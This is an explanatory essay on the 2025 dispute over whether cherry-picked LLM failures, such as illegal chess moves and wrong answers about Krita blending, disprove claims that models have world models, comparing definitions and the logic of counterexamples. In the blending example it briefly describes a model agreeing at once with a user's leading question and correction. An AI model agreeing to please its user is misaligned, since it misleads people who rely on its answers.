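# Whether cherry-picked failures of large language models can disprove claims that they possess world models

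## The 2025 dispute over the essay "LLMs aren't world models"

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text with words that plausibly follow it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all use LLMs to answer users' questions. LLMs write working code and do well in hard exams, but they also make mistakes that look absurd to anyone who knows the subject. Some critics conclude from these mistakes that LLMs have no world model, meaning no internal representation of the things their words are about, such as the pieces on a chessboard. Defenders answer that anyone can collect mistakes from a system that gives millions of answers a day, and that such a collection proves very little. In August 2025 a programmer and his readers argued about this in public, and both sides made some concessions.

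### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The model receives each token as a number and doesn't directly receive its letters, so a question about spelling can be harder for it than a question about history.

The model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The formula takes the tokens so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay.

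Developers find good weights by trial and correction on an enormous amount of text. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* explains that the model is trained to predict the next token in a sequence. At each point the network assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the usual penalty is −log p. The penalty is about 0.69 if p is 0.5 and about 0.11 if p is 0.9. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this a vast number of times.

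That penalty has no term for chess or for truth. When the text is the record of a chess game, the network lowers its penalty by giving a high probability to the move that actually came next. The penalty is the same whether the network got that probability by keeping track of the pieces or from a resemblance to thousands of other game records. So we can't tell from the training task alone which of the two the network has learned, or how much of each.

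After training a model to predict the next token, developers usually train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. "Reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, rely heavily on this stage. It complicates any argument that starts from next-token prediction, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right rather than on whether it resembles what somebody wrote.

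### Kreinin's examples

Yossi Kreinin, a programmer who blogs as yosefk, published *LLMs aren't world models* on 10 August 2025. He made what he called a weak claim, that LLMs learn things about the world only by accident and that nobody has given a reason to count on the accident in any defined set of circumstances. He did not claim that they are useless or that they learn nothing about the world. He noted that the lists of numbers that represent words inside them plainly capture something about gender, since "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen".

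A year or two before writing the essay, Kreinin played chess against a newly released model that a friend, a better player than he is, had judged at least as good as himself. Kreinin deliberately played weak moves, which the model had seen far less often in training than the good opening moves found in books. It replied sensibly, with cheerful commentary, until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. It lost a few moves later. When he tried again while writing the essay, the model lost track of the board by move 9.

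This is a better test than it may look, because in a standard opening, remembering other games and tracking the pieces lead to the same replies, so good play there doesn't show which one the model is doing. Weak moves lead to positions where memory helps less. Kreinin attributes the collapse to the fact that, in his view, knowing where the pieces are would help only very marginally in predicting the text of chess games and commentary. He offers no measurement to support this, and it could be false even if his account of the game is accurate.

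Kreinin anticipated the objection that nobody sells LLMs as chess players, so the chess failure might have some silly cause that no one has bothered to fix. He therefore turned to a subject closer to what developers care about, using an example from the painting program Krita. Artists in Krita stack layers of colour, and a "blending mode" is the rule for combining a layer with what lies beneath it. Kreinin asked an LLM for the formula behind the mode called Normal. The answer, as he paraphrased it, was that Normal uses no mathematical formula and displays the upper layer's colour, potentially affected by its transparency, with no calculation involving the layer below.

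That is wrong. van Hövell tot Westerflier, Luisac and colleagues, in *Mix*, a page of Krita's own manual, describe Normal as mixing the upper colour with the lower one in proportion to the transparency. W3C (2012), the standards body for the web, gives the general formula for simple blending of this kind, and when the lower layer is fully opaque it reduces to

result = a × upper + (1 − a) × lower

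where a is the opacity of the upper layer, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Take an upper layer with brightness 200 and opacity 0.25, over a lower layer with brightness 100. The result is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. Now paint the lower layer black, with brightness 0, and leave the upper layer alone. The result falls to 50. If the lower layer played no part in the calculation, the picture could not have changed.

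The model's answer is correct in one case, when a = 1 and the lower layer contributes nothing. Introductory descriptions of Normal mode often cover only that case, so the wording may well come from human writing. But the answer also mentions transparency, and it makes no sense for a partly transparent layer to let nothing through.

Kreinin expected readers to say that a different prompt would get a correct explanation. He agreed that it would, but said this shows only that the model can put the right words after the question, and he still considered the wrong answer just as good as evidence. But if a correct answer counts as mere words while a wrong one counts as missing knowledge, no answer could count in the model's favour, and the examples add nothing to his argument. He needs a reason to think that the correct answer came from something shallower than knowledge of blending. The chess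 game gives some reason to think so in its own case, because the model failed where familiar moves ran out, but the Krita question has no similar pattern.

His harder example concerns associativity. An operation is associative when grouping doesn't affect the result, as with (2 + 3) + 4 and 2 + (3 + 4). Painting programs rely on this property. Reblending ten layers at every brush stroke would be slow, so the program stores, or caches, one blend of the layers below the current one and another of the layers above it. Kreinin asked whether blending, as common software libraries do it, is associative, and if it isn't, how this caching can work. The model answered that blending is not associative and that caching solves the problem. Caching can't solve it, because if grouping mattered, the picture would change whenever the artist selected layer 5 instead of layer 6, and in practice it stays the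 same. When Kreinin pointed this out, the model agreed immediately.

The facts about blending are messier than the essay lets on. Bourke, in *Image Compositing in Computer Graphics*, shows one blending function that isn't associative and credits Bruce Wallace and Marc Levoy, and later Thomas Porter and Tom Duff, with one that is. Two half-transparent white layers over a black background bring out the difference (call white 1 and black 0):

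- Added one at a time from the bottom, the layers take the brightness to 0.5 and then to 0.75.
- Bourke's non-associative function, if it blends the two white layers first, gives the pair an opacity of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Over black the result is 0.5, visibly darker.
- Porter and Duff's function gives the pair an opacity of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the result is 0.75 whichever way the layers are grouped.

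Hargreaves explains in *Premultiplied alpha and image composition* that, with conventional blending, a game programmer can't replace a series of drawing operations with a stored image of their result. So "not associative" is a defensible answer about some software. The mistake was to combine it with a caching scheme that requires blending to be associative. If anything, this makes the example stronger, because the two halves of the answer conflict under any blending formula.

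Kreinin admitted that his question was leading. It contained both suspicions, and a model that tends to agree with its user might simply have confirmed them. He therefore described another case, in which the model disagreed with him. Standard Python has long had a global lock that stops two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) from executing Python code at the same moment, and its developers have been working on a version without it. Kreinin asked what would happen in that version if several threads added items to one list. The model answered that the program could corrupt its own memory, and it cited crash reports as support. He objected that these were bug reports, which suggests that Python's developers regard such crashes as defects to repair. The model held to its answer through repeated objections, so excessive agreeableness can't explain this exchange, though it may explain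 the one about blending.

Kreinin's weakest example comes from arithmetic. He used to ask LLMs to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, and they would list properties of 2 and 4 and then state the result. He wanted the proof 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4, which needs only the definitions of 2, 3 and 4 and, again, associativity, the rule that allows the brackets to be moved. By 2025 the models were citing the Peano axioms, a standard foundation for arithmetic, and Kreinin conceded that the output "probably counts as a proof". His remaining objection, that it wasn't the simple proof he would expect from something that understood the question, is closer to a preference about proofs than to a failure by the models.

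### Gary Marcus's illegal moves

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, had already made much the same argument as Kreinin in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, published in June 2025. He also used chess as an example. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, he wrote, but billions are possible by the middle of a game, so a program that imitates recorded games will play well early and badly later.

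In one of Marcus's examples, unlike Kreinin's, ChatGPT both stated a rule correctly and broke it. When Marcus asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, ChatGPT correctly said no and gave a correct explanation. Yet in a game that a reader had sent him, it moved its queen over a knight. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT doesn't consult the rule it can recite before each move, but it doesn't show that the program keeps no record of the board at all.

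Marcus then asked Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, to try o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one position o3, playing White, tried to capture on d7 with a pawn, which was illegal because it would have exposed White's king to Black's queen. Acher reported that he could quickly force an illegal move, once after only four moves, and that he saw no apparent progress in chess among general reasoning models. However, a commenter on Hacker News quoted a September 2025 update that described GPT-5 as able to beat an average player on chess.com.

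Marcus also played noughts and crosses against Grok 3, using the letters y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok continued the game without acknowledging his line of three. He took the chess and noughts and crosses examples as support for a far broader conclusion than Kreinin's, that LLMs never induce proper world models of anything. He acknowledged one apparently solid result against this conclusion, a network that seemed to maintain a representation of the Othello board.

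This pattern of argument is older than either essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* summarised Marcus as arguing that language models lack a specific skill called world-modelling because they make ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. The post replied that people don't have tidy world models either, and that they have messy habits of thought that come close to one when things go well.

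Readers of the 2025 essay raised a related objection on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One wrote that people sometimes play illegal moves too, and that failing to show reasoning does not prove a player can't reason. Someone replied that this misdescribed Marcus's argument, which did not rest on a single failure. The reply is partly fair, because Marcus had a dozen or so examples from different fields, but he had chosen all of them himself.

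### The exchange on Hacker News

Kreinin's essay reached the same site within days, and he joined the discussion. The discussion opened with a link to a paper on training a language model to play chess. Kreinin quoted the paper's finding that the model's playing strength jumped once 99.8% of its moves were legal. He replied that making legal moves is easy, and that a model that falls short of around 100% hasn't learned what chess is at some basic level. A commenter on Hacker News who had played for years at school guessed that, even after hundreds of hours of play, about two in a thousand of his own moves were illegal, which is the same 99.8% rate.

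The commenter's account is one man's recollection, but it weakens Kreinin's standard, since nobody would say that this player had no idea what chess is. It doesn't account for every example, though. His mistakes often came from not noticing that moving a piece would expose his own king to check. Moving the pinned pawn in Marcus's essay is the same kind of mistake, but moving a knight that isn't on the board is harder to explain that way.

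The main challenge came from a user called libraryofbabel, who wrote that Kreinin had reasoned from first principles after "cherry picking what it gets wrong" and should have engaged with interpretability research, which studies how networks represent things internally. LLMs had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that sets new problems each year. Libraryofbabel took this to mean that they had "a pretty good world model of mathematics", and argued that one failure to prove 2 + 2 = 4 in the particular way Kreinin wanted didn't disprove it. The commenter granted that LLMs' world models are imperfect, but added that humans' are too.

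Kreinin conceded the central point, that failure can't disprove success, but added that it "can disprove a theory of how this success is achieved". He also said he had much better examples than 2 + 2 = 4, which he had cited as something that more or less works these days.

His distinction is the most useful point in the thread. The Olympiad result shows that a model solved certain problems. The claim that it used a world model of mathematics to do so is an explanation of that result, and libraryofbabel had moved from the result to the explanation without much argument. Another user pressed this point, arguing that the new problems might resemble old ones closely enough for a model to combine familiar solutions. libraryofbabel replied that recognising which technique fits a new problem, and applying it, already requires some working model of mathematics. By this stage the two were partly disagreeing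 about what "world model" means.

In a longer comment, libraryofbabel accepted many of the flaws that Kreinin had listed but objected to his conclusion. Libraryofbabel argued that the essay moved from flaws in LLMs' world models to a fundamental inability to form workable ones, when reinforcement learning had already improved those models for particular tasks. Kreinin replied that he had never denied that LLMs learn about the world. He wrote that they are "not compelled by their training objective" to do so, and that he had no better description than "happy accidents" for the cases where they do. He added that he didn't really know how developers make them good at mathematics. This gap is a problem for his case, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers, so the resulting success is hard to call an accident.

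Commenters on Hacker News also disagreed about what the interpretability research showed. One read it as support for Kreinin, arguing that a network may hold several partial representations of a subject without a single consistent one behind them. Others complained that Kreinin hadn't said which model gave which answer, and one reported getting a reasonable reply to the Krita question from ChatGPT.

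Kreinin and libraryofbabel both thought that LLMs represent some things about the world imperfectly, so it isn't clear whether a missing knight is supposed to refute the claim that the model tracks the board at all or only the claim that it does so reliably. The knight might also have gone missing for reasons that have little to do with chess, much as a spelling mistake can come from the way text is split into tokens. Nobody in the thread knew how many sensible answers Kreinin had passed over before he found his bad ones. For a failure to disprove a theory of how a model succeeds, somebody has to state the theory precisely enough for the failure to contradict it, or look inside the network and check. Kreinin also predicted that LLMs will never do certain things, and a list of their mistakes in 2025 isn't enough to establish that.

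## What the claim says and which versions one counterexample refutes

A commenter on Hacker News complained that Kreinin's essay never defines "world model". Kreinin answered that the meaning depends on which world a problem belongs to, and that in chess it covers where the pieces are and which moves are legal. That definition is workable for chess, but other people in the dispute use the term quite differently, and the same illegal move can be strong evidence against a world model under one definition and hardly any evidence under another.

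In the argument about LLMs, "world model" means a representation inside a network. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) uses the term differently, for a new category of AI systems that companies are developing to simulate the physical world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a system with "world model" in its name need not contain such a representation.

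### Rival definitions

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of some entities in some slice of the world. In his view, an ant has one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. So does a video game, which stores the location of every character. He accepts that a world model can be incomplete and sometimes wrong, but he wants it to be trustworthy.

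Marcus also wants a world model to be explicit. A programmer can point to where a video game stores a character's position, and Marcus objects that nobody can do this with an LLM. He is firmer in a later essay, *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, where he requires "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" of time, space, causality, people and so on. The essay discusses Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta to build his own world models, and Marcus dismisses LeCun's design as one more opaque neural network.

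If a world model must be explicit by definition, though, an opaque network would lack one even if it played a million games without an illegal move. The chess examples matter only to the rest of Marcus's definition, which requires the model to be stable and up to date.

Cognitive scientists have a definition that doesn't require explicit storage. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, describe world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real things and processes. A street map preserves structure because streets that cross in the city also cross on the map. "Causal" means that the representation also captures how one thing leads to another, so a person can use it to predict what will happen. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, summarise this tradition and add that the representations must be "behaviorally efficacious",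 meaning that they must affect behaviour.

To illustrate the idea, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. Somebody who pictures the objects would hardly notice the change of words. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rare phrases than for common ones. They call the ability to give good answers "instrumental knowledge" and reserve "worldly knowledge" for answers that draw on a world model.

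The definition by Li and colleagues is the most exact, and an experimenter can test it. Take a chess game, W. Somebody writes down the moves, which turns the game into text; call this step α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the text into internal activity. Now suppose that a simple function g, which researchers call a probe, turns this activity into a diagram of the board. The network contains a model of the board if

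φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

where φ is the direct route from the game to the diagram, the one an onlooker takes by glancing at the table. In other words, reading the board off the network gives the same diagram as looking at the board.

Without further conditions, almost any network would pass. The function g has to be simple, because a complicated one could work out the diagram even if the network had not. An equally simple function must also not be able to get the diagram from the text. If every game record came with a printed diagram, finding the diagram inside the network would be little evidence of what it had learned. Li and colleagues also ask whether the network uses the representation, which researchers test by changing it and observing the output.

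They require the network only to represent the current position, not to work out the results of moves. That makes their definition weaker than Yildirim and Paul's, which includes processes, and much weaker than Marcus's.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also starts from states, but it tests the model's behaviour. It defines a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. Data fit the world model if the right output depends only on the state. In chess, for example, White can bring out its knights in either order while Black makes the same reply. The two move records differ but lead to the same position, so a system that relies on the position should treat both records alike.

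Kreinin's own test is also behavioural. He checks whether moves are legal, because a player needs to know where the pieces are to make legal moves. Li and colleagues reject a similar inference in the other direction, from perfect accuracy to a world model. Their example is a program that predicts the next board state in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. All its predictions would be correct, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

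### One illegal move under each definition

A hypothetical chess game illustrates the differences. In a common opening, White's bishop captures a black knight on c6 and a black pawn recaptures, so c6 now holds a pawn. A network playing Black then tries to move its knight from c6 to d4. The move is illegal because Black's only remaining knight is still on its starting square and can't reach d4. Researchers read the board from the network's activity and find 63 of the 64 squares correct, but c6 still shows a knight. When they change that entry to a pawn, the network stops trying to move the knight.

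The network fails Kreinin's test because it misrepresents where the pieces are. It probably meets the definition of Li and colleagues, who accept that networks rarely compute anything perfectly. The knight move is legal on the board that the network represents, so the blunder is evidence that the network was using its world model. Marcus would fail the network because its world model isn't explicit. He could also object that it missed an update, though he allows for some inaccuracy. Yildirim and Paul would ask how much of the game's structure the network preserves, and their answer would be a matter of degree.

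Conversely, a lookup table could pass Kreinin's test after each player has moved twice, without representing the board. There are 197,281 possible sequences of moves up to that point, and a table with a legal reply to each would pass in every game.

The definitions also distinguish Kreinin's missing knight from the queen that jumped over a knight in Marcus's essay. A missing knight suggests that the network represents the position incorrectly, whereas a jumping queen could come from a network that represents every piece correctly and misapplies the rule for queens. The queen's move therefore refutes the claim only if the definition covers the rules as well as the positions, in which case it's as damaging as the missing knight. In a footnote, Marcus mentions a third notion, from a DeepMind paper, which defines a world model as a function that predicts the next state from the current state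 and an action. He doubts such a function is enough for general intelligence, but he concedes that on a broad enough reading of "state" perhaps any sort of model would qualify.

### The specificity problem

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss a general form of this difficulty, which they call the specificity problem. Before anyone can say whether an LLM has some mental ability, they have to decide how finely to define it. Take their example of belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, but if a belief is only whatever lets a system make simple assertions or choose actions to suit the circumstances, then a chess computer has beliefs.

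A fine-grained definition of a world model of chess might require that it never makes mistakes, works in bizarre positions, and still works if someone renames the pieces. Marcus's game of noughts and crosses with the letters y and z is a test of the last kind. A coarse definition might require only that some information about the board exists somewhere in the network. One absurd move refutes the claim that a language model has a world model under the fine-grained definition, but barely counts against it under the coarse one. Two people can therefore agree about every move in a game and still disagree about whether the language model has a world model.

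The argument that Astral Codex Ten attributed to Marcus relies on a fine-grained definition of a world model. Ridiculous mistakes show that a language model lacks a world model only if anything able to model the world would never make them. That premise is true only if "model the world" means something close to "model it without serious error".

People don't meet that standard. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions, and the people chose the right one only 71% of the time. Their answers were affected by changes that should make no difference to someone with a structured world model. They reasoned better about someone standing north of Chicago than about someone standing north of a painting. When the soup was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, people often failed to infer that the soup would get colder. Inattention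 doesn't explain this very well, because a second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again. The best models did better, with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. The models whose mistakes most resembled people's were less accurate.

Some of the scenarios are ambiguous, as Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge, so the 71% may make people look worse than they are. But a critic who treats failure on a reworded problem as proof that there is no world model must also conclude that people have no world model of soup. Studdiford and Lupyan more or less accept this, concluding that people and LLMs both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. Inside the models they found both abstract representations and ones tied to the particular content, and the human-like answers came mainly from the content-specific ones. So a network may contain an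 abstract representation that has little effect on its answers, which is why the condition about affecting behaviour matters.

The question is still meaningful despite the specificity problem, because someone can choose a definition, state it and test it. *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* acknowledges that the notion isn't rigorously defined and recommends asking what questions a given world model should be able to answer, how easily the system should get answers from it, and how much it should help in new situations. For chess, the questions might be which piece stands on each square and which moves are legal, in positions that no player has reached before. Once the questions are fixed, it matters whether the claim is that the model can answer all, most or some of them.

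### Existential, universal, generic and graded claims

Suppose a failure is genuine, meaning that it comes only from a missing or faulty representation of the subject and not from another cause, such as the way software splits text into tokens. Whether it refutes a claim then depends on the claim's logical form.

| Claim | Form | What one genuine failure does |
|---|---|---|
| "There is some domain that this LLM models." | Existential | Leaves it standing |
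| "This LLM models every domain its training text describes." | Universal | Refutes it |
| "This LLM never makes an illegal chess move." | Universal | Refutes it |
| "LLMs have world models." | Generic | Counts as an exception, which the claim may tolerate |
| "At least 99% of this LLM's moves are legal in positions of a stated kind." | Graded | Lowers confidence slightly; the rate of failure decides |

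The philosopher Karl Popper made the contrast between universal and existential statements central to his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. Popper's asymmetry is that observation can refute universal statements but not prove them, and can prove existential statements but not refute them. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it, because the next one may be black. A single white raven proves "there is a white raven", but no number of black ravens can refute it, because a white one may be somewhere nobody has looked.

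Denying a claim therefore changes what kind of evidence can refute it. "There is no perpetual motion machine" is a universal claim, even though it is phrased as one about existence, and one working machine would refute it. Critics of LLMs make many claims of this kind. When Marcus says that LLMs never induce proper world models "of anything", his claim is true only if they fail in every domain. A list of a dozen blunders can't establish that, however bad the blunders are, and one success would refute it.

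He himself describes a possible success, a small network trained on Othello games that seemed to represent the board. He could save his claim by narrowing it in either of two ways. He could reply that this network isn't an LLM in the usual sense, since it never read ordinary language, but then the claim would no longer cover what next-token training can do in general. Or he could reply that the network's representation isn't explicit enough to be "proper", which would make the claim true by definition of any opaque network.

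Popper's asymmetry applies fully only when an existential claim is unrestricted. No number of failures can refute "This LLM models some domain or other", because there's always another domain to try. For the same reason, a user learns almost nothing from the claim. "This LLM keeps track of the pieces throughout this game" specifies a domain, so one error, such as leaving out a knight that is still on the board, could refute it.

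In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether chess models are sound, meaning that they never predict an invalid move after any valid sequence of moves. They trained a large set of models, some on random games and some on high-quality games, and then built adversaries, which are programs that choose valid moves to push a model into predicting an invalid one. None of the models was sound. Searching for failures deliberately doesn't weaken this result, because soundness is a universal claim and so covers the positions a hostile opponent would choose.

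The study also found that some training methods and choices of data improved soundness considerably. A yes-or-no test of soundness would hide this improvement, because every model in the study would get the same result. Refuting a universal claim is easy, but it often leaves most of what people wanted to know unanswered.

Most people in the dispute speak in generics, which are general statements without "all", "some" or "most". "Dogs have four legs" is a generic, and a dog that has lost a leg doesn't refute it. Marcus relied on this tolerance for exceptions when he mocked an image generator for drawing a five-legged puppy, while conceding that a very small number of real dogs have five legs. Linguists haven't found a fixed proportion of cases that makes a generic true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't, and people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very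 few carry it.

That makes "LLMs have world models" and "LLMs don't have world models" both hard to refute. Someone who holds the first can dismiss a missing knight as an exception, like a three-legged dog, and someone who holds the second can dismiss an Olympiad medal the same way. Neither is making a logical mistake, but neither has said how many exceptions would be too many. Kreinin partly noticed the problem in a footnote, where he complained that you can't say an LLM does something, because it sometimes fails, or that it doesn't, because it sometimes succeeds. This treats "does" and "doesn't" as if they meant "always" and "never". He added that you can't discuss the real rates of success and failure either, because nobody records them. That practical complaint is fair, and recording the rates would address it.

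A graded claim gives a degree of accuracy over a range of cases. Suppose a model's moves are legal 99.8% of the time in positions from ordinary games. If it makes 40 moves per game, someone who played it a hundred times could expect to collect about eight illegal moves, and the claim of 99.8% accuracy would still be true.

Kreinin's two games are harder to dismiss. If 99.8% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, the chance of an illegal move within the first ten is about 2%. The chance of this happening in both games is about 1 in 2,500, compared with about 42% for models whose moves are legal only 90% of the time. So if he played only those two games, and if losing track of the board means making an illegal move, they are substantial evidence that his opponents fell well short of 99.8%. But they are evidence about a particular R, games against someone who deliberately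 plays weak moves. The same models could have been much more accurate in ordinary openings.

The degree d also needs a unit, such as a single square or the whole board. If a probe reads each of 64 squares correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes on different squares are independent, it gets the whole board right only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). Critics could therefore report either 99% or 53% accuracy from the same experiment.

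Even under the definition based on reading and changing a network's activity, having a world model is a matter of degree. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes an experiment on networks trained on a puzzle cube. The experimenters replaced each network's representation of the cube's position with that of another position and counted how often its next move suited the new position. This happened more often in networks explicitly trained to represent the cube, which suggests that those networks relied on the representation more. A yes-or-no answer to whether a network has a world model would omit this difference.

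### Does predicting text force a model to learn about the world?

Kreinin's most ambitious claim is about an argument for world models rather than the models themselves. Kreinin writes that the whole case for thinking LLMs learn about the world is that they have to understand it as a side effect of modelling text, and that their failure to learn "the first thing about chess" soundly refutes this.

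The argument he has in mind is roughly that training should push a network towards representing the board in a chess game. What people write about a game depends on what happened on the board, so a network that represents the board can predict the text better, and training favours better prediction. The network also has to compress the training text because, as Yildirim and Paul note, it has too few weights to memorise it all. One good way to compress a description of a process is to represent the process that produced it.

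The weak point is the assumption that a network will learn a world model because that is one good way to compress text. Yildirim and Paul admit that there are many ways to compress a body of text, and that in 2023 it took a leap of faith to believe that LLMs recover causal abstractions of the world. Against the critics, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "predicting the next token" is a very general description that covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, can count as a task in logic. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training objective doesn't imply that it can't.

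The universal version of the claim is that training on text compels a model to learn every world the text describes. Chess is a severe test of this version, because the training data presumably contain millions of games and the rules in plain English. If a model really has failed to learn chess after all that, this single domain is enough to refute the universal version, and Kreinin's step works against it.

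The claim also has a graded version. Yildirim and Paul suggest that what a model learns about the world reflects a trade-off between the resources needed to represent something in detail and the demands of common training tasks. A rough idea of how liquids behave is enough to predict whether a spill will run left or right, but tracing its exact path takes a much finer simulation. On this view, a general LLM should have a detailed model of some things, a crude model of others, and almost no model of things that seldom help it make predictions.

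Chess doesn't refute the graded version. If Kreinin is right that tracking the pieces would hardly help a model predict chess text, the graded version implies that a general LLM will track them badly. A defender of that version could therefore explain the failure the same way he does. He also overstates the failure. His opponent replied sensibly to unusual moves until about move 10, which takes more than the most basic knowledge of chess, though much less than knowing the game.

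Defenders of the graded version can explain away any failure by saying that learning the thing wouldn't have helped the model enough in training. To avoid this, they have to say in advance where learning should help. They can fairly safely predict that a network will represent a game better when the game makes up its whole training data. The Othello network fits this prediction, since its designers trained it on more than a million games and could then read the board from its activity. Balogh and Jelasity's finding that the choice of data affects soundness also fits.

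The evidence from ordinary language is less encouraging. Yildirim and Paul cite a 2021 study that compared language models' representations of colours with how similar the colours look to people, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Colour is a simple domain that people write about constantly, so this result counts against the view that plentiful text is enough. However, Yildirim and Paul expected larger and better-trained models to do better, and a result from 2021 is weak evidence about current ones.

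Quanta Magazine reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself given enough training data, including video and 3D simulations. No single failure can refute that prediction, because the model may not have had enough data yet and the companies can always add more. It can still become a bad bet if failures stop getting rarer as the data grow.

Kreinin's position lies between these. He says that nobody can count on LLMs to learn a world model "in any defined and broad set of circumstances". This is a universal denial, so one well-established exception would refute it. The Othello result doesn't, because training on a single board game is well defined but not broad. Requiring breadth is reasonable, but he would have to say how much is enough. And if whether an LLM learns a world model depends in a regular way on how much the representation helps prediction,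 "accident" is the wrong word for the cases where it learns one.

### "No world model whatsoever"

Another commenter on Hacker News went much further than Kreinin, writing that because LLMs can't count the Bs in "blueberry", they "clearly don't have any world model whatsoever". This conclusion covers every domain, but the evidence comes only from spelling. Even if the miscount shows that a model has no representation of the letters in words, it shows nothing about the model's representation of a chessboard or a street plan. The argument needs a further premise, such as that any system able to model anything must be able to model spelling. Nobody defended such a premise, and it looks false, since a person who has never learned to read can know a city very well.

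The same comment mentioned that networks have addition "overfit into a few nodes". The commenter meant this as a dismissal, but a compact internal mechanism for addition might well count as a small world model under the definition of Li and colleagues, who use arithmetic as an example. If it did, that alone would refute the "whatsoever". Kreinin didn't join in, and said he forgives LLMs mistakes caused by the way software splits up words. His essay also accepts that they represent something about gender.

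The claim about letters also had problems. One user put the blueberry question to GPT-5 and got the right answer, two. Others said GPT-5 had got such questions wrong in the previous few days, at least when it answered without working through the problem first. Both reports could easily be true, because "GPT-5" referred to more than one way of running the system, and even the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different attempts, as GPT-4 did with the sphere and the cube.

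### What a single failure is about

A failure is first of all a fact about one version of one model, given one prompt in one domain. When readers complained that Kreinin hadn't said which model gave which answer, he replied that he had used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Google's AI Overviews, and that there was no fundamental difference in how they work. One reader then tried the colour-blending question on two Google models and reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded.

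If all these systems work on the same principle, Pro's success is as informative about that principle as Flash's failure, so a claim about LLMs in general can't rest on Flash alone. Flash's failure refutes the claim that the principle guarantees a correct understanding of blending. The opposite claim, that the principle rules out such an understanding, is refuted by Pro's success if Pro's answer came from understanding and not from a memorised explanation, but Kreinin disputes that it did.

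Repetition matters for a similar reason. Kreinin gave "nothing ever reproduces" as a reason for not publishing his full conversations. Popper thought a stray occurrence wasn't enough to overthrow a theory, and asked for an effect that others could reproduce. An authentic record of one game with an illegal move is enough to refute the claim that a model never makes one. But to judge claims that it can't track a chessboard, or that it usually can, a reader needs to know the model's version and settings, the moves that led to the failure, and what happened when somebody tried the same moves again.

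## Why a wrong answer need not mean a missing ability

A language model may play an illegal chess move because it has lost track of the board, but it may also have misread the notation or been asked to answer without first working through the position. A critic who cites the move as evidence against a world model has to show that a missing ability explains it better than these other causes.

### The robustness argument

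Grzankowski and colleagues compare such a critic to a tutor who concludes that a student understands arithmetic because the student does well on the tutor's tests. The tutor then learns that the student does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Understanding doesn't explain that pattern well. The student may have cheated, or may have memorised the answers because the tutor kept reusing questions.

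They set out the same reasoning about LLMs in three steps:

1. If a model has some ability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which the ability suffices.
2. The model fails some task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

Whether step 1 is true depends on what "suffices" means. To play a legal move, a player must know how the pieces move as well as where they stand, read the position from the experimenter's text, and write the reply in the required form. If "suffices" means that the task requires nothing beyond the ability, step 1 is hard to dispute, but hardly any chess task qualifies, so the critic will struggle to establish step 2. If a task qualifies merely because it involves the ability, step 2 is easy to establish, but step 1 is false.

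Step 3 supports only lowering our confidence, which is less than critics usually want. How far we should lower it depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same task. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%, and thinks a model with a world model of chess would get a certain question wrong 5% of the time, and a model without one 50% of the time. One wrong answer lowers their confidence to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If the question is worded so awkwardly that even the capable model would fail 40% of the time, the same wrong answer lowers it only to about 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90).

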